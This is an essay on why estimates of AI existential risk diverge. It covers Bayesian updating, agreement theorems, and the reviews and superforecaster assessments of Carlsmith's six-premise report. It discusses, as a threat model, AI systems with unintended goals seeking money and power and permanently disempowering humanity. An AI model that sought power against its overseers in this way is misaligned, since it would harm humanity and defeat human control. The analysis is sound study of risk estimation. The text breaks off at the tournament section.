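# Do disagreements about AI danger come from unequal information or from different priors and models?

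## What sharing evidence should do to a disagreement

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about whether it will end in disaster. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). People in the field call such a figure a person's P(doom). The event is usually called existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but studies define it differently, so a figure means little without its definition.

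The spread in estimates matters in practice because a government that put the risk at 50% would act differently from one that put it at 0.5%. How to respond depends on why people disagree. If they have seen different evidence, publishing and discussing more of it should help. If they would still disagree after reading all the same material, more reading will do little to resolve the disagreement, and anyone who has to make a decision will need another way to deal with the remaining range.

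An information gap is a disagreement that exists because one party has evidence or arguments that the other lacks, and it should shrink once they share them. An interpretive gap is a disagreement that remains when both parties have the same evidence. They may have different priors, which are the probabilities they gave a claim before considering that evidence, or different models of what the evidence means. For example, if a laboratory reports that its newest model behaved well in every safety test, a reader who trusts the tests will be reassured, while a reader who thinks a dangerous model would also behave well in them will learn almost nothing. Most real disputes presumably involve unequal information, different priors and different models, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

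### Bayes' rule and three pairs of readers

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence ought to change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and 50% to odds of 1 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. The rule is then one multiplication:

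posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If people read the same evidence in the same way, their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, using natural logarithms in the figures below) therefore move by the same amount wherever they start. Strictly, Bayes' rule covers only observations, because an ideal reasoner would already have thought of every argument. Real people have not, so a new argument can move them much as a new fact does.

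Two readers, Ada and Ben, both start at 10%. Ada then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, which moves her odds from 1:9 to 1:1. She is now at 50%, while Ben is still at 10%. When Ada shows Ben the evidence, he multiplies his odds by the same 9 and also reaches 50%. Their disagreement came entirely from unequal information, so sharing the evidence ends it.

Now suppose Ada starts at 50% and Ben at 1%, and both see evidence with a ratio of 4. Ada's odds go from 1 to 4, which is 80%. Ben's go from 1/99 to 4/99, which is 3.9%. They drew the same lesson from the evidence and moved in the same direction, but the gap between them grew from 49 percentage points to 76, even though it stayed the same in log-odds.

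In the last case, both start at 10% and see the same evidence, but Ada gives it a likelihood ratio of 4 and Ben gives it 1/2. Ada rises to 31% and Ben falls to 5%, so they disagree only after seeing the same evidence.

| Pair | Before sharing or reading | After | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prior, only one has seen the evidence | 50% and 10% | 50% and 50% | 40, then 0 | 2.2, then 0 |
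| Different priors, same reading | 50% and 1% | 80% and 3.9% | 49, then 76 | 4.6, then 4.6 |
| Same prior, different readings | 10% and 10% | 31% and 5% | 0, then 26 | 0, then 2.1 |

How much convergence a study finds depends heavily on the scale it uses. Suppose the readers at 50% and 1% see reassuring evidence instead, with a ratio of 1/4. They fall to 20% and 0.25%, and the gap shrinks from 49 points to about 20. A study that reported only percentage points would show a large convergence, although the readers' priors and readings of the evidence are no closer than before. Strong evidence of danger can also shrink the percentage-point gap. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 4, would move the same two readers from their original positions to 99.9% and 91%. Most people would call that agreement, and for many practical purposes it is, but the log-odds gap is still 4.6.

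Priors and readings are also harder to separate than the table suggests, because a prior about a claim can turn into a judgement about a source. Suppose Ada and Ben both think it 80% likely that a certain institute is reliable, meaning that it announces a danger only where there is one. An unreliable institute would announce a danger whatever the facts. The institute now announces a danger. The announcement was certain if the danger is real and had a 20% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 5 for both readers. Ada's probability for the danger rises from 50% to 83%, and Ben's rises from 1% to 4.8%. Both also revise their opinion of the institute. Ada now thinks it 67% likely to be reliable, while Ben, who finds a false alarm far more likely than a real danger, thinks it 4% likely. When the institute announces another, unrelated danger, Ada will give the announcement a ratio of 3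 and Ben a ratio barely above 1. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, but they now read a source differently after starting with the same opinion of it, because they had different priors about the first danger.

### Agreement between people who share a prior

In these examples Ada could show Ben her evidence. People often can't do that, or don't have time, so they share only the estimates they drew from their evidence. Under one assumption, exchanging estimates is enough to resolve the disagreement.

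Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different information. For the probabilities to be common knowledge, both people must know them, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end. In Aumann's view, two people reach this point if they tell each other their probabilities and trust each other.

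The proof starts with the set S of all situations that are still possible as far as the two people commonly know. Ada's private information divides S into groups. If it is common knowledge that she says 30%, she must say 30% in every group, so her probability over S as a whole is also 30%. By the same reasoning, Ben's number is his probability over S as a whole. Because they share a prior, these two probabilities are equal, so Ben must also say 30%.

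Aumann added a small example, retold here with cards, to show that two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is either the 1 or the 4. Ada learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Ada puts the probability of the claim at 1/2, and Ben, who has ruled out only the 4, puts it at 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's number in advance, but they still disagree because Ben can't rule out that Ada was told "high", in which case she would not have known what number he would give.

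*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) turns the theorem into a procedure. Two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information take turns announcing their probabilities and revising them, and they always end in agreement. In the card example, Ben learns nothing from Ada's opening 1/2, since she would say the same with either a low or a high card. Ben's 1/3 makes it public that the card is not the 4. If Ada had been told "high", she would now know that it was the 3 and would announce 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 as well.

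So a person can give the same answer twice and convey something new the second time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat their conflicting probabilities until the last round and only then agree. Exchanging probabilities doesn't always reveal everything each person knows, however. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the discussion forum LessWrong gives an example in which Alice and Bob each privately roll a fair die and estimate the probability that the dice match. Whatever they roll, both estimates are 1/6. They agree from the start, so exchanging probabilities never changes their estimates, even if both rolled a six and would see that the dice match if they looked at each other's. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that making the dice slightly unfair would remove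 the problem, because each probability would then reveal the roll behind it. They found that, with probability 1, the pair reaches in a single step the estimate they would have reached by pooling their information directly.

That last result is reassuring about ideal reasoners but much less so about people. If Ada says 50% and Ben says 10%, the procedure requires Ben to ask what Ada could have seen that would lead her to say 50%, rather than settle on a number in between. Aumann's coin example shows how quickly this becomes hard. Someone who starts with every bias of the coin equally likely and tosses one head should give a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss. Someone who starts with the same assumption and tosses three heads and one tail should also say 2/3. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the number is based on can't tell how much weight to give it. The listener is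 in a far worse position in a dispute about AI, where a stated 10% might be based on ten years of work or one afternoon of reading. The LessWrong review concludes that people who want to agree usually need to share their observations and analysis, not just their probabilities.

Another limit is that a study generally can't prove that two people have different priors just by recording the probabilities they announce to each other. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite exchange of probabilities, however odd, could be the beginning of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, unless one person claims complete certainty and the other doesn't agree at once. In one of their examples, the two speakers agree on 1/4 four times in a row and then jump together to 3/4. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues,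 and common priors*, found a criterion that can prove from announced probabilities alone that two people don't share a prior, but it works only on an infinite record.

A study in which two camps exchange estimates for eight weeks and still disagree therefore cannot prove that their priors differ. It is still decent evidence that something besides missing information keeps them apart, because reasoners with a common prior ordinarily agree after one step, and only highly contrived information structures make them disagree for many rounds. We can't tell from the estimates alone what else is keeping the camps apart.

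### Whether differing priors need a justification

The arguments for agreement so far all assume a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that rational people must have one, because people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, every honest disagreement comes from a difference in information. Aumann was cautious about this. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, which might count against Harsanyi, but he did not think this conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. He also noted that trying to reconcile people's estimates makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not if the differences are innate.

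In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) gives a different argument for common priors, based on where priors come from. A person can have beliefs about how she got her prior, for example through genes or upbringing. Hanson calls the probabilities that express these beliefs a pre-prior. He requires her prior to equal what she would get by updating her pre-prior on which person received which prior.

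Suppose Ada is more pessimistic than Ben by temperament and accepts that, whatever the world is like, they could just as easily have had each other's temperaments. Then her having the pessimistic prior and his having the optimistic one is no evidence about the world, and Hanson's condition requires the two priors to be the same. To keep her own, Ada has to believe that the process that produced it tracked the truth, so that she would have been pessimistic only in a world where pessimism was more appropriate. She must also believe that Ben's prior tracks the truth only as far as it varies with hers. Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the disagreement to their genes, because the same rules of inheritance apply to both and have no connection with the size of the universe.

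The argument doesn't require both sides to have the same priors, but it does require a reason for the difference. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% might answer that her general distrust of dramatic predictions has served her well on past questions. That is a respectable answer, but both sides can inspect her track record, so it counts as evidence rather than as part of her prior. If the record is good, the other side should give it some weight too.

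Whether rationality requires Hanson's condition is open to dispute. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a later discussion of the idea, calls the argument "not clearly right", but grants that it would strongly support common priors if it were. The condition requires people to hold beliefs about a stage before they had any beliefs, and someone may reasonably deny that there is any fact about what those should be. The argument also concerns how people ought to reason, and in practice people do differ in temperament and starting assumptions. If Hanson is right, two sides whose interpretations differ because of their priors can still ask each other why those starting points deserve trust.

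### Why more evidence may not be enough

An older and less philosophical reason to expect agreement is that evidence accumulates. In the textbook model, two people watch the same long series of signals, each of which is either *a* or *b*. Both know how often *a* appears if the claim is true and how often if it is false. Each new signal multiplies their odds, and the combined likelihood ratio grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any prior other than 0 or 1. The readers who went from 50% and 1% to 99.9% and 91% were converging in this way.

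Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, change one assumption by making the two people slightly unsure how often *a* appears if the claim is true and if it is false. After a very long series, both know the actual frequency, 60% for example, and they agree about what the next thousand signals will look like. They still have to compare how plausible a frequency of 60% is if the claim is true with how plausible it is if the claim is false. That comparison gives a single, finite likelihood ratio, which the two people may assess differently. More signals only confirm the 60%, so they do not make the ratio any larger. Even if the two people agree on the ratio, multiplying their prior odds by a finite number does not remove the difference between them.

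Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every version of the textbook model, a vanishingly small amount of doubt about the signals can leave both people almost certain to end up with significantly different beliefs. This is possible because each person can be nearly sure that he will learn the truth and that the other person will not. Whether disagreement lasts depends on how each person's doubts are distributed. In the family of cases they work out in detail, it lasts when improbable frequencies keep a fairly substantial probability (polynomial tails, in statistical terms) and disappears when that probability falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. They also show that beliefs may come close together for a long time before moving apart again, so disagreement that narrows at first may not end in agreement.

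Their examples make the assumption look reasonable. Nuclear residue at one site in a country suggests a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites seems to prove it. But residue everywhere inspectors look suggests that the instruments are faulty. Similarly, economists who think peer effects are small are more likely to blame a study's data or methods if it finds large ones. This is the same problem as in the institute example, except that here the disagreement may persist however many more studies are done.

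Disputes about AI risk seem closer to this model than to the textbook one. No one has observed how often civilisations survive building advanced AI, so no one can calibrate the signals against outcomes. Two people could predict next year's test results for new models equally well, yet one could assign those results a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other a ratio of 1/2. Persistent disagreement therefore does not show that anyone is irrational. The political scientist John Bullock, who studied how partisans respond to political news, likewise argues that learning need not bring Bayesians into agreement and that a failure to agree is never clear evidence of bias.

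### Three methods

If this is right, a test has to do more than bring two people together. The simplest method is a common evidence packet, a body of material that all parties read before giving their estimates. It directly addresses the information gap, because afterwards neither side can say that the other hasn't seen the main arguments.

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which opponents agree on questions, tests or forecasts that bear on their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the practice and promoted it as a replacement for the usual journal exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In 2001 he published one with his opponent Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. When both sides commit in advance to what a result would mean, they write down something close to their likelihood ratios, which normally stay hidden in disagreements about how to interpret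 evidence.

Double crux is a method for conversations between two people who disagree. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main question, and the two people look for one that would change both their minds. The method comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques.

### What a failure to converge can mean

Two camps may read the same packet of evidence, discuss it at length, and finish about as far apart as they began. This doesn't prove that they interpret the evidence differently, because several more ordinary explanations would also account for it.

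A disagreement may persist after evidence is shared because the participants haven't fully absorbed it. Someone who starts at 10% and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 should reach 50%, but someone who skims it might multiply the odds by only 3 and stop at 25%. The 25-point difference looks like a difference in interpretation but is an information gap. Tacit knowledge has a similar effect. An engineer who has trained large models may have a sense of how they fail that can't be written down, so both sides can read the same documents without having the same evidence.

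People also defer to their own group. This can be rational, since the estimates of well-informed colleagues are evidence, as the agreement theorems imply. But an argument can then change a person's own view while barely changing the estimate they report. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that his estimate after allowing for what other people think was 10% to 20%. A study that collects only the second kind of estimate may miss most of the change in people's views. Motivated reasoning may also limit how far people update. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann, in conversation, that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. Both sides of this dispute have something to protect, such as a career spent warning about AI or building it.

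Finally, the two camps may be answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from 46%, for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. Christiano's own estimate depends on the outcome in question. He gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about 20% that most people die in that period.

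More recent estimates have the same problem. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time horizon, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years adds up to 50% over about 66 years, so Hubinger and Irving might hold the same view. Williams's figure is probably a real outlier, given the short horizon, but his condition makes it impossible to say by how much. Vagueness can also hide a disagreement, if two people both say 10% but mean different events.

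Social pressure and outside news are other reasons to doubt convergence. People who discuss their estimates face to face may give way to be agreeable, or because the other side has more status, and then return to their old numbers once they are home. If a startling new AI model appears between the first estimate and the last, both camps may move for reasons unrelated to the packet. Even a uniform response to the news will widen or narrow the gap in percentage points, as the case of the readers at 50% and 1% shows.

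Agreement can also come from drawing on the same sources. Kauk put the survey question quoted above to 241 language models and found that the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human researchers. About a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have made independent judgements, and that their answers more plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. People who have all read the same three essays might converge in a similar way, and it would be a mistake to count their views as independent.

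A clean test would therefore ask everyone the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe, deadline and conditions about regulation. The treatment group would all read the same packet and show that they understood it, for instance by stating the opposing case in terms its supporters accept. Before and after reading, they would privately give two estimates, one based on their own impression and one that takes other people's opinions into account. A randomly assigned control group would answer on the same dates without reading anything, and subtracting the change in its estimates would remove the effect of the news. Tacit knowledge is the hardest thing to equalise, and the best an organiser can do is probably to recruit people with similar hands-on experience on both sides.

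The organisers would also need to know what each participant had read beforehand. Someone whose estimate does not change may assign the packet a likelihood ratio of 1, or may have taken the material into account years ago, and the final estimates look the same in both cases. Organisers could ask each person whether each item was new to them and how much more probable it would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If the two sides give similar ratios and finish as far apart in log-odds as they began, their disagreement comes from their priors. Their models of the evidence differ on any items where the ratios diverge.

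## One report, many readers: the reviews of Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report is the nearest thing to a shared set of evidence on AI risk. It splits the case for worry into six premises and gives a probability for each. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to read the report and give their own probabilities. Because they all answered questions about the same text, we can trace their disagreements to particular premises, which we couldn't do with only a list of P(doom) figures.

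### The six premises

Carlsmith's report is about one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so an AI system that makes plans has a reason to acquire them. If people build very capable systems with the wrong goals and lose control of them, the systems may take power from humanity permanently. Carlsmith estimated how likely this was to happen by 2070.

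Carlsmith limited his argument to what he called APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
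|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
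| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, applies only to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Because the probabilities are conditional in this way, multiplying all six in the column gives the probability that every premise is true, which is about 5%. Carlsmith used "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Such an event need not involve extinction.

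He was unsure of these figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. A fivefold difference between two reviewers is therefore smaller than the tenfold range of one careful author's own central estimate.

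### What twelve reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, the last in July 2023. Four reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

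| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
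| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
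| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. Without the two lowest totals, the ratio is still about 190. The median is about 3%. Seven reviewers gave totals below Carlsmith's original 5%, and five gave totals above it.

Thorstad's tiny figure comes mainly from two premises. He thought APS systems more likely by 2070 than Carlsmith did, but his probability for alignment difficulty was 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his probability for disempowerment was 80 times lower. Together these two differences reduce his total by a factor of 32,000. He had read the argument that systems with many different goals would seek power, and he objected that there was too little positive support for it in the report.

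Similar totals can also hide large disagreements. Wallace and the software engineer both ended at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thought damage on the scale of a trillion dollars was almost certain if the first three premises held. The engineer thought the systems were very likely to arrive and hard to align, but expected early accidents to prompt corrections before damage reached that scale.

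### Tracing one disagreement through the premises

Garfinkel and Lifland make a good pair for the arithmetic, because each one's stated total matches the product of his six answers. Lifland's 30% is about 74 times Garfinkel's 0.4%. In log-odds they are about as far apart as the readers at 50% and 1% in the earlier example. Dividing Lifland's probability for each premise by Garfinkel's shows where the 74 comes from:

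2.17 (timelines) × 1.13 (incentives) × 5 (alignment difficulty) × 1.8 (high-impact failures) × 2.67 (disempowerment) × 1.27 (catastrophe) ≈ 74

Garfinkel and Lifland differ most on alignment difficulty. Garfinkel thought it might well be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he distrusted the comparison with human evolution, which pessimists use to argue that training can produce goals nobody intended. If he adopted Lifland's 75% for alignment difficulty alone, his total would rise from 0.4% to 2%. Adopting Lifland's figure for disempowerment as well would bring it to 5.4%. The other four premises account for the remaining factor of 5.6 between their totals, though none of them looks like a dramatic disagreement on its own.

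A disagreement made up of many smaller ones is hard to resolve by finding a single decisive question. Carlsmith saw his disagreement with Soares in a similar way. He said he gave more weight to optimistic possibilities on many questions, including how easy alignment would be, how fast AI would advance and how competently society would respond. He therefore saw a real chance that several premises were false, while Soares was over 90% sure they were true, and these differences added up.

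### Superforecasters read the same report

Open Philanthropy also funded a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. In September 2022, twenty-one of them independently answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's views and other superforecasters added forecasts. It collected final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, compared the results with his own figures.

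| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 (median) | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

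By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians, which is only a rough guide, gives about a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. If the first three are true, the chance that the last three are also true is 0.5% by the superforecasters' medians and 25% by Carlsmith's estimates. The typical superforecaster accepted that powerful, planning AI was coming and would be hard to align, but expected people to contain the damage. Many also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considered this largely an ethical question and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

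The published results class ten of the original 21 superforecasters as AI experts. Their median total was 0.15%, and the other eleven, some of whom gave no exact figure, were typically at a few tenths of a percent. The ten were more pessimistic about alignment difficulty, with a median of 65% against 40%, but their median was 13.5% against 40% for high-impact failures and 20% against 95% for catastrophe. These groups are too small for firm conclusions about experts, but knowing more about AI didn't bring this group's totals up to those of Lifland or Soares. The twelve written reviewers, several of whom had worked on AI risk for years, had a median about ten times that of the superforecasters working alone.

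The superforecasters' total rose from 0.3% to 1%, and the cause is hard to identify. They had discussed the questions in the meantime, but new people had also joined, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Without a control group, the effects of these changes can't be separated.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. This figure is higher than their 1% because it assumes AGI arrives and has a later deadline, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

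Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people gave lower numbers. He accepted that he had to lower it a little, since higher numbers from them would have made him more worried. He also suggested that much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the considerations rather than which ones were in play. If he is right, the disagreement was mainly about interpretation.

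### How much evidence the readers shared

An exchange about warning shots, meaning early AI accidents that alarm people enough to act, gives some direct support for that reading. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, expected society to waste any such warning. He predicted that even after the coronavirus pandemic, governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the review, found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. Both men knew about all of these events but disagreed about which were the better guide to AI.

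The reviews can't show how much of the spread came from differences in interpretation, because nobody recorded what the reviewers believed before they read the report. Garfinkel, who ended at 0.4%, may have started at 4%, at 0.1%, or at 0.4%. Reading the report could have greatly narrowed the disagreement and still left the range in the table.

Open Philanthropy also chose whom to ask, so the reviewers' median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar problem in his own case, since he discussed AI risk mostly with people who were already worried about it.

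Reading the same report did not give the reviewers equal evidence. Soares drew on years of thinking at MIRI about how an AI might gain a decisive advantage, for example by designing microscopic machines, and the report did not depend on such scenarios. The report also gave readers little shared evidence on timelines. Carlsmith took his 65% from forecasts and investigations that the report doesn't discuss, and he invited readers to substitute their own figures. Reviewers' estimates ran from 10% to over 99%, and unequal information could explain much of that range. Carlsmith also wrote only briefly about the catastrophe premise. If we leave out both premises, Garfinkel's and Lifland's combined estimates for the remaining four, which the report argues for at length, still differ by a factor of 27.

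Some of the remaining disagreement comes from wording. Carlsmith warned that people who disagreed about a premise might be interpreting it differently. One superforecaster gave two complete sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Soares used his own concept of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's. The computer scientist who put the probability of the catastrophe premise far below 0.1% may have misunderstood it.

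The shared premises can show where the two sides disagree after both have read the main argument. They also make it much less plausible that the disagreement exists because people with low estimates have never come across the case for worry.

### Does multiplying premises push the total down?

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. If someone divides a claim into several steps and tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each, their estimates will tend to cluster around 50%, so the product will be small whatever the claim is. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, which made Soares suspect that it mostly reflected the method. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver argued that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the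 Republican presidential nomination, each at about even odds, and so had roughly a 2% chance.

More fundamentally, people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If Trump had already passed three stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, and his chances at the fourth should have been well above even. Likewise, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment is probably very hard or institutions are weak, which makes disempowerment more likely too. Soares added that choosing which outcome to divide into steps itself biases the estimate. Someone could equally say that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these steps gives humanity a 22.5% chance of survival.

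Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. In an appendix to the report, he compresses the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the total is still about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. His main reply was that some claims require many things to go a certain way, and that stating them in one step hides this. For example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be tiny. He argued that if a common cause links the steps, that cause should be made a premise. He also questioned Soares's survival argument, because humanity might survive without all three of its conditions. In the report, he grants that his total is a lower bound, since a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

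The reviews contain a few hints about the size of the effect. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. Kokotajlo, who shared Soares's worry about the method, gave a total of 65%, although his answers multiply to 44%. Two superforecasters gave totals of 5% and 15%, although their answers multiply to about 0.007% and 0.4%. Each total equals that forecaster's answer for disempowerment, so they may have read that conditional question as a question about the overall probability.

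These comparisons suggest that the format lowers some people's totals, perhaps by a third in Kokotajlo's case. That effect is small compared with the 190-fold spread among people who mostly answered the same six questions. It could be larger for people with middling views, whose answers are closer to 50%. A proper test would randomly assign readers to give an estimate in one, three or six steps.

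### What has happened to these estimates since

These figures are now several years old. The "above 10%" of May 2022 is the latest estimate in Carlsmith's report, and he has since moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Aschenbrenner, who had given APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070, argued in a widely read series of essays in 2024 that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027. Thorstad still has doubts about power-seeking, and in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) he argues that mathematical results about AI systems' incentives to gain power do not establish what the case for catastrophe needs.

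Events have weakened the doubts about incentives more than any others. In a 2025 discussion under the LessWrong post *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky mocked the report for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter replied that the premise concerned strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter still gave the premise only a 90% to 95% chance, because some other kind of AI might prove more competitive by the time people could build APS systems. A third participant thought even that estimate was too low and offered to bet on it, since companies were plainly trying to build such systems already. They agreed about what companies were doing, but the report never defined how strong a "strong incentive" had to be.

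## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had to persuade one another, unlike the twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report in writing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Its organisers included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, and the economist Ezra Karger.

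The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. A summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but this must be a mistake, because it also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

### Four stages and three kinds of reward

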